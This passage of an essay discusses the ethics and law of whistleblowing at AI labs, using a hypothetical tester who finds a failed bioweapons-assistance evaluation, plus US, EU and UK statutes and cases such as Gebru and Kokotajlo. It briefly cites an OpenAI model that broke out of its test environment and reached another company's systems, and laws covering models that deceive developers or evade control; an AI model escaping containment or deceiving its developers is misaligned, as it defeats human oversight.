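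Requiring serious harm to justify whistleblowing leaves out some grave wrongs. A lab that secretly trained a model on customers' private messages might never noticeably harm any of them, but the customers would still have a strong claim to know.

Requiring employees to try internal channels gives the company a chance to fix the problem, or to correct the employee if they are mistaken. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, objects that internal reporting is safer for people with seniority and credibility than for others, and may let managers bury a concern and punish whoever raised it. Dana, whose visa depends on the job, has more to fear than a colleague who is a citizen. But Kenyon also discusses a later version of the condition, which requires employees to use internal channels only as far as is reasonable and safe, and this answers most of the objection. The philosopher Sissela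 Bok similarly allowed people to skip the usual channels when there is no time, or when the institution would silence them.

De George's rule oddly makes evidence a condition only for a duty to blow the whistle. Taken literally, it permits an engineer to tell the press about a hunch, provided the hunch concerns something serious and the board has heard it first. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* is stricter, holding that nobody should disclose information they know to be false or that lacks adequate evidence. This is the better rule for going public, although a reasonable suspicion should be enough for a report to the board.

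The requirement of strong evidence that publicity will work may excuse nearly everyone from reporting, since few people can be confident of that beforehand. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers it examined had not trusted that anyone would act. In a survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80 percent named effectiveness as one of the two considerations that would matter most in deciding whether to report, while about 40 percent chose protection from retaliation.

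De George defends his view by arguing that people need not make huge sacrifices that will probably achieve nothing. *Whistle-blowing and morality* makes a related objection to engineering textbooks that treat every permissible disclosure as a duty, arguing that whistleblowing can't be both mandatory and heroic. De George avoids this mistake by separating permissible disclosures from obligatory ones. But he sets the standard for a duty too high when the stakes are very large. If a disclosure had a one-in-five chance of preventing thousands of deaths, most people would think an insider with good evidence ought to make it, even if it required considerable personal sacrifice.

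### Davis's alternative

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that theories like De George's do not fit what people know about actual whistleblowers, who often bear a heavy burden, seldom prevent harm, and sometimes come forward when there is no harm left to prevent. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer whose testimony to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster is a classic case of whistleblowing, even though it came too late to save the crew.

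Davis based the duty on complicity instead. According to Kenyon's paraphrase, an insider must blow the whistle if:

1. They know about the matter because of their involvement in the organisation.
2. They belong to it voluntarily.
3. They believe that it is acting wrongly.
4. They believe that their involvement contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue if they say nothing.
5. These beliefs are both justified and true.

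Someone can meet all these conditions without evidence that speaking out will work. The purpose is to stop taking part in the wrongdoing, even if others continue. If Dana's test reports help the lab convince customers that a failed model is safe, Dana contributes to the deception by keeping quiet.

Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the classic cases. They argue, for example, that Boisjoly's testimony could help prevent the next accident. Davis's theory also has the awkward result of excluding people who have already left, because it limits whistleblowers to current insiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rules out Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who revealed secret US surveillance programmes.

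A more serious problem is that, under this theory, an insider who contributes nothing to a wrong has no duty to report it, however much harm they could prevent. Suppose an accountant at a lab finds proof that a model about to go on sale will cause deaths. The accountant ought to tell someone, even though they had no part in making the model. Either complicity or the chance to prevent harm can be reason enough to speak.

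### Whistleblowing as part of the job

De George and Davis both describe an individual who defies an organisation. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola argue that such individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an organisation's ordinary practices of accountability. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on this view, people in an organisation depend on one another to perform their roles, so one person's wrongdoing is a failure of the whole organisation, and colleagues who report it help the organisation correct itself.

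Jing objects that this assumes a transparent organisation that wants to correct itself, whereas bodies such as intelligence agencies may be secretive by design. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* adds that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to stop a wrong, and so in their responsibility for it. It also argues that disclosure should remain a last resort. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), Ceva and Bocchiola themselves suggest using both kinds of theory together, one for extraordinary acts of conscience and the other for routine reporting.

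The table shows what the three theories imply for some cases at a lab.

| Case | De George | Davis | Ceva and Bocchiola |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester learns that the lab lied about a model it no longer uses. | The conditions don't apply unless the lie could still cause harm. | Duty, if the tester's work helps to keep up the lie. | Duty to report it so that the lab can answer for it. |
| An accountant finds proof that a new model will cause deaths. | Duty, if the board does nothing and publicity would work. | No duty, because the accountant doesn't contribute. | Duty to use the lab's reporting channels. |
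| An engineer can prove that a model is dangerous but expects the public to ignore it. | Permissible after trying the board, but not a duty. | Duty, if the engineer's work contributes to the danger. | Duty to report it internally. Going public may be praiseworthy. |

### Lawful, uncertain and secret dangers

De George had defective products in mind, and some of his conditions are harder to apply to AI. A company may break no law by releasing a model that failed its own test. None of these theories requires the conduct to be illegal, but a regulator with no power to stop the release may not be "able to effect action". Legal protection for an employee who reports the release is a separate question.

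AI dangers are also uncertain. De George wrote of harm that "will be done", which would exclude most of them. Expected harm is a better standard, but it can't be the only consideration, because researchers who think AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone could use it to justify disclosing almost anything about a frontier lab. A disclosure is much easier to justify if it would also correct a false impression, for instance when the lab has hidden a result or secretly abandoned a safeguard that people rely on. Someone who objects to a risk that the lab openly admits can argue against it without revealing anything.

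Employees usually have more time to use internal channels when the harm has not happened yet. The release date may still be a firm deadline, especially if the lab plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them once others have copied them.

The evidence is often confidential, and sometimes dangerous in itself. To prove that a model helps people make viruses, Dana might have to show its answers. Kumar and Santoro want a disclosure to be as informative as possible "for a given audience". Here, a regulator with secure systems may need the full answers, but a newspaper should get at most the score and the date. The newspaper's readers can't check the claim themselves, so they have to trust Dana unless an independent auditor checks it for them. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes a reporting procedure for AI agents that places an auditor between a company's compliance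 staff and the regulator, and the same order would suit human whistleblowers.

### Dana's choice of recipient

Suppose Dana's lab plans to release a model in three weeks. Dana has seen a results sheet showing that the model gave usable help with eight of the 100 virus requests, above the limit of five. A manager has dismissed Dana's objection. Dana thinks there is a 30 percent chance of having misread the sheet, which might show results for an earlier version of the model.

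Dana could tell the board, a regulator or the press. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), disclosure to the public raises the most ethical questions, and the invented figures in the table suggest why. Each score is the expected benefit minus the expected harms, on a scale where stopping a dangerous release is worth 100 points.

| Recipient | Chance of stopping a dangerous release | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of exposed secrets | Score with a 30% chance of misreading | Score with a 10% chance of misreading |
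|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 30% | 2 | 0 | 20.4 | 26.8 |
| Regulator | 40% | 20 | 0 | 22 | 34 |
| Press | 45% | 60 | 15 | −1.5 | 19.5 |

Going to the press has an expected benefit of 31.5 points, which is 70 percent of 45. The 30 percent chance of a false alarm subtracts 18 points and the exposed secrets subtract another 15, so the expected harm slightly exceeds the benefit. A false alarm would do much less harm if Dana told the board, since directors can have someone check the sheet before anyone else hears about it.

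The regulator scores slightly higher than the board, but Dana could go to the board first, and to the regulator only if the board refused to act on a real failure. If the board would always discover a misreading, this plan would score 40, much higher than either recipient alone. But if the board took so long that the regulator could no longer stop the release, the plan would score only 20.4, and Dana should have gone to the regulator first.

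Dana therefore has good reason to tell the board now, despite the doubt, and as a tester probably has a duty to. If the board refuses to act, or can't act in time, Dana may go to the regulator, and should present the finding as a likely failure that needs checking. Dana should not go to the press while there is a 30 percent chance of a misreading, although De George's conditions would permit it once the board had refused. Davis's theory is hard to use here because it imposes a duty to disclose only if Dana's belief is true, which Dana can't know when deciding.

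Dana's best next step is probably to ask the colleague who runs the tests to look at the sheet. If that cuts the chance of a misreading to 10 percent, going to the press would do more good than harm, but going to the regulator would still be better. Going to the press makes sense if the regulator has no authority over the release or ignores the report. Even then, Dana should leave out the model's answers.

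### The case against disclosure

A false alarm may delay a useful product, harm colleagues who did nothing wrong and make people less likely to believe the next warning. A disclosure can be a mistake even if every document in it is genuine, because the insider may not know that another team has already fixed the problem.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar makes a similar argument about leaks of state secrets. In Kumar and Santoro's summary, he argues that leakers lack the context to foresee the consequences, that nobody elected or appointed them to decide what the public should know, and that they weaken the trust an organisation needs. Kumar and Santoro reply that everyone makes decisions with incomplete information, and that a leaker who gives citizens evidence of wrongdoing is appealing to their authority, not usurping it. Incomplete information is a good reason to go first to someone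 who knows more, but it can't justify silence when that person is hiding the problem.

Sagar also worries about malicious leakers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that moral reasons apparently helped motivate at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers it studied, but well-documented whistleblowers may not be typical of everyone who leaks. Kumar and Santoro propose assessing intent with a "harm test", which a person passes if they expect to lose more than they gain by disclosing. An employee who bet against the company's shares before leaking a damaging result would fail. But if passing were a strict requirement, the test would also exclude honest whistleblowers in any country that protected and rewarded them well.

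Duties of confidence still matter when disclosure is justified. The Ethics Centre thinks that a whistleblower who rightly breaks a promise may still have to make amends. A researcher can limit the breach by disclosing only what the recipient needs. This matters especially at an AI lab, where a file that proves negligence might also show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards, or help a rival build a similar model with fewer safeguards.

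The number of insiders who could blow the whistle creates a further problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the person most optimistic about acting decides for everyone, and that person is especially likely to be mistaken. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

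Suppose a disclosure would do more harm than good, and each insider has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. With n insiders, the chance that at least one discloses is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If everyone must first persuade a colleague who is equally likely to be wrong, each person's chance of a mistaken disclosure falls to 1 percent.

| Insiders | Chance of a mistaken disclosure if each decides alone | Chance if each must first persuade a colleague |
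|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position talk to one another where they can, and give weight to what the group would decide. But colleagues at a lab share the same financial interests, so their errors are not independent and a majority may well favour silence. This is another reason to consult somebody outside the company, such as a lawyer.

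Fear of retaliation can also prevent disclosures that ought to happen. If each of 20 insiders independently has only a 0.5 percent chance of disclosing, there is about a 90 percent chance that nobody will. The unilateralist's curse, the risk that one insider who misjudges the situation will act when the others rightly hold back, is a strong argument against going to the press alone. It is a weak argument against telling a board or regulator, who can check a report before acting on it.

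### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees can't exhaust a company's channels if it has none that they trust. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs complained about this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about their systems' dangers. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem, and ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal acts, although many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked the labs to make four commitments:

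1. The company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested shares or other benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let present and former employees raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
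4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

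The last request was the most controversial, since it would protect people who break a confidentiality agreement. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go public. This resembles De George's rule about internal channels, except that it excuses employees from using a channel if the company hasn't provided an adequate one. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate, so a company and a whistleblower could easily disagree about whether it was time to go public.

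The labs have adopted parts of this. On 18 May, before the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "embarrassed" that departing employees could have lost vested shares under the company's exit agreement, and promised to change it, according to TechRepublic. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which gives staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith.

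The same month, Anthropic amended its safety policy to promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and the 2026 version still forbids retaliation against those who do. At both companies, reports go mainly to people inside the company, but the signatories also wanted a way to report anonymously to regulators and an independent organisation. Neither company has promised to tolerate the public release of confidential information after other processes fail.

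Google's code of conduct, which also covers Google DeepMind, forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. A researcher there who thought a model was too dangerous to release might have no such violation to report.

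## What the law protects

Labs can rewrite their own policies, so an employee who plans to refuse work or report a danger should also know how far the law would protect them. That depends on where they work, whom they tell and whether the danger breaks any rule. This section describes the law as of early December 2026 unless it gives another date. Many cases depend on small details of wording, so anyone planning to act should see a lawyer first.

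### Employment at will

In every US state except Montana, employment is at will by default. An employer can dismiss someone at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A lab can therefore usually fire a researcher for declining an assignment, even if the refusal is a matter of conscience.

Most US states let employers fire people without giving a reason, but make an exception for employees who refuse to break the law. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by an oil company employee who said he was fired for refusing to help fix petrol prices. Statutes also protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, bars companies with publicly traded shares from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders.

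These exceptions do little to protect someone who objects to a danger that is serious but legal. Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at Ortho Pharmaceutical, opposed developing a liquid medicine for infants and the elderly because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a dismissal could be wrongful if it violated a clear public policy, and that a professional code might sometimes express such a policy. But it found no policy against this research, and the company still needed official approval to test the drug on people. The court feared chaos if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. An AI researcher who refuses lawful work is in much the same position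 as Pierce, but has a weaker professional code to cite.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no single federal whistleblower law would fill this gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they come from government employees. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

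Their summary leaves out a partial exception. Two federal statutes, one for defence contractors and one for other contractors, protect employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger. Google and OpenAI have military contracts, so some of their staff may qualify. A company could dispute whether the danger was closely enough related to the contract, and the statutes exclude some intelligence work.

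### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Its whistleblower rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Dana tests models for dangerous abilities and almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who only makes models faster probably doesn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

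A covered employee can report two kinds of thing. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
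2. It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 200 people to harm themselves, one at a time, because there would be no single incident. An employee's correct prediction of the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified either, because the definition requires something far more destructive. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The law would therefore have given little help to DeepMind researchers who objected to Google's Pentagon deal.

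The law also protects employees who report a violation of SB 53's own safety rules, and they need not show that 50 lives are at risk. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they describe the law as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. If Dana's lab has published the limit of five virus requests in its framework, releasing a model that helped with eight is probably a violation. But the lab may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Dana's legal protection can weaken in the same way as a red line that refers to the company's policy.

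The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside organisations that evaluate models.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. Monthly updates are little use to someone worried about a release in three weeks. Even so, Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with providing a secure channel and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

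Suppose Dana reports the failed test and the lab fires Dana two weeks later for poor performance. In court, Dana would first have to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The lab would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired Dana anyway. This helps Dana considerably, because an employee can seldom prove what a manager was thinking. A judge can also order the lab to stop retaliating before the trial, and to pay Dana's legal fees if Dana wins.

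Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager, and anyone who refuses to take part in illegal activity. SB 53 expressly preserves these employees' right to report violations of its rules. A company that retaliates may owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) also lists damages and legal fees. SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful to AI researchers by making some dangerous conduct illegal, such as ignoring a published safety framework, so that they can report it or refuse to take part.

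### New York's two laws

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act, published as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes many of the same duties as California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report most critical safety incidents. Anyone, including an employee, may report an incident to a new state office, but the act does not protect employees who do. The original bill had whistleblower protections, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

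New York's general employment law makes up for much of this. Section 740 of the Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers any activity that an employee has reason to think poses a "substantial and specific danger" to people's health or safety, even if the activity is legal. The employee may report it to a supervisor or a public body, or refuse to take part in it. The law also protects contractors and former employees, and it has no restriction by role and no threshold of 50 casualties. A researcher in a lab's New York office can therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

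Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and won't act. Philosophers make similar exceptions to the duty to try internal channels first. An employee has two years to sue and can get the job back, with compensation for lost pay and benefits, which might include unvested shares. An employee who sues without any basis may have to pay the company's legal costs.

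Section 740 also counts a threat to report a worker to the immigration authorities as retaliation. That would help Dana against a vindictive manager, but it wouldn't extend a visa that depends on the job.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced in May by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would protect people in the AI industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is legal. It would also stop employers from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. Pierce wanted a right to refuse the work, and the New Jersey court objected that this would let individuals second-guess lawful decisions. Companies could raise the same objection to this bill, but it seems weaker here because an employee who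 reports a danger to an official is only asking somebody else to check it.

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, and extended them to contractors, in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the defence bill by 15 October, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. The AI protections do not appear to have become law by 5 December.

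Two narrower bills might help some researchers. One, which three House members introduced on 9 October, would protect whistleblowers at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The other, a Senate bill to expand protections for contractors, was on the House's floor listing for 30 November, Newsroom America reported.

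Other proposals could weaken state protections. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

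A federal law could override SB 53. General laws such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive, because they aren't about AI. But section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, so if Congress overrode SB 53's safety rules, Californians would have fewer violations to report. New Yorkers would lose less, since section 740 also protects reports of dangers that break no law.

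### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's whistleblower directive (Directive 2019/1937) required member states to pass laws protecting people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, this protection has also covered reports of breaches of that act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, and may go to an authority without telling their employer first. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

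EU law leaves a smaller gap in protection for people who report lawful but dangerous conduct than the law in most of the United States does. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so releasing a model without taking these steps may be a breach. The EU whistleblower directive also covers reports of conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. However, the AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and the directive doesn't cover classified information.

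The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it in any official EU language and stay anonymous even while answering follow-up questions. For the first eight months, the EU Whistleblower Directive protected them only if their report also concerned a field it already covered, such as product safety. A researcher in San Francisco can also send a report, but probably couldn't rely on a European court to get their job back.

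The directive can protect someone who goes to the press. They must first have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response, normally within three months. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem effectively. This is much closer to the ethical case for disclosure as a last resort than anything in SB 53.

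In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". The danger need not involve breaking the law, and a contract cannot remove the protection. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in another part of the Act's list of qualifying concerns as meaning more probable than not. If that also applies to safety, a researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may not qualify. Workers can report to their employer or to a regulator on an official list, but Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. They can go to the press only under stricter conditions, for example if they have already told their employer and it is reasonable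 to go further.

### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

A lab can lawfully forbid its staff to publish model weights, training methods or unreleased test results, but it can't use a confidentiality agreement to block every report to the government. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So Dana could show a lawyer the failed result if releasing the model might violate SB 53. This protection wouldn't apply if the release were legal everywhere.

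The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a broader rule for its own field. Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, bars anyone from hindering a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over such an agreement, although it knew of no employee the wording had silenced. The rule covers private companies too. If a lab told investors that a model had passed a test it failed, an employee could report this to the SEC even if their contract forbade it. The rule doesn't protect talking to a journalist, or reporting a danger that nobody misled investors about.

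In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also objected to a non-disparagement clause, which barred employees from criticising the company and made no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. If the complaint describes the agreements accurately, they very probably broke Rule 21F-17.

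Non-disparagement clauses can forbid criticism that is true and reveals no secret. US companies can generally ask for one in return for severance pay, so a researcher who wants to resign publicly should read the severance agreement before accepting it. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that employers may not even offer most ordinary employees very broad non-disparagement terms, but later boards often reverse such rulings.

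### When employees act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven machinists whom a company had fired for walking out of a bitterly cold factory. Lab employees could probably rely on the act if they jointly demanded protection from retaliation, since that concerns their own working conditions.

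The law gives less protection to a joint protest about danger to the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not for themselves or their colleagues. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Lab employees who published a letter calling their company's model unsafe might lose for the same reason. They would have a better case if the letter also concerned their own treatment, such as pressure to sign misleading test reports.

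The act also excludes independent contractors, managers, and supervisors who use their own judgement to direct other people's work. Many team leaders at labs are probably supervisors in this sense, so the act may not protect the people whose signatures would worry a company most.

### Dana's options

In California, Dana should report before resigning, because SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former staff. Someone who resigns on principle usually has no claim for retaliation unless the employer made the job intolerable. If Dana has an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, Dana normally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor or leave the country.

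The table shows Dana's position on 5 December 2026 if the lab is about to release the failed model. The last column applies if Dana works in an EU country.

| Dana's act | California | US federal law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with the release | Protected if helping would break the law, for example because the release breaches the lab's published framework. | No general protection for refusing lawful work. | The directive covers reports, not refusals. National law usually requires a valid reason for dismissal. |
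| Reports to a regulator | Protected if Dana reasonably believes there is a catastrophic risk or a violation, and tells the attorney general or a federal authority. | Protected on some subjects, such as securities fraud, and possibly if the lab is a federal contractor. | Protected since 2 August 2026 for suspected breaches of the AI Act. |
| Speaks to a journalist | No protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5. | Generally no protection. | Protected if an authority has failed to act, or in an emergency. |
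| Resigns publicly | Dana may leave and give a general reason, but has no right to the unvested shares and must still keep the lab's secrets. | The same. Dana can still contact the SEC about securities violations. | Dana must give any notice the contract requires. The directive still protects reports made after leaving. |

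## What refusal and whistleblowing have cost

Courts mostly compensate people for retaliation after they have lost a job. Before acting, Dana would want to know what has happened to others who refused, objected or reported. In the best-known AI cases, the employer and the employee disagree about why the employee left.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the energy use, learned biases and other dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. That November, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it.

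Gebru and Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, described the dispute in two emails published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told an internal mailing list that she had alerted the policy and publicity staff before writing the paper and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In a meeting called at a few hours' notice, she learned that she had about a week to retract it. A manager offered only to read her the objections from a confidential document. Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper for review a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Their accounts of the timing could both be true, because Gebru described telling the policy staff about a planned paper and Dean described the submission of a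 finished one.

Gebru confirmed that she had set conditions for staying at Google and had offered to "work on a last date" if it refused them, but denied that she had resigned, The Next Web (2020) reports. According to Dean, one condition was that Google reveal everyone it had consulted about the paper and exactly what they had said. Google replied that it couldn't agree to two of the conditions and was "accepting your resignation", according to the text she posted, which Blavity quotes. Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed because her message to the mailing list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. Gebru told reporters that Google had fired her over that message, in which she accused the company of paying lip service to diversity, Fortune (2020) reports.

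Gebru's departure was closer to a dismissal than to the resignation Google described. Google had some basis for its version, because she had offered to leave and agree on a date, but it chose the date itself and gave her conduct as the reason. Anyone who presents a red line as a set of conditions for staying should be ready for the employer to treat it as a resignation, effective that day.

Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, used a program to search her work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Her supporters saw this as retaliation. Whatever Google's motive, her search gave it a separate reason to dismiss her, which is a good reason for employees to ask a lawyer how to collect evidence before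 they start.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024 after gradually losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reporting that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Some had seven days to decide. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which a California employment lawyer called "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports.

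Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking shares worth about $2 million, according to TIME. He estimated that they made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he was risking the shares only for the right to criticise OpenAI, not to reveal its secrets. He said afterwards that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

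In May 2024, after Vox described the agreement, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such terms and had his signature, so he had the chance to know, though chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them. Kokotajlo therefore presumably kept his shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

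Like OpenAI, Anthropic had restricted criticism. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said the company was removing them.

Former employees who keep their vested shares may still be unable to sell them. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that their vested OpenAI shares were still locked up, made up a "huge proportion" of their net worth, and were a source of stress.

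### Dismissals over confidential information

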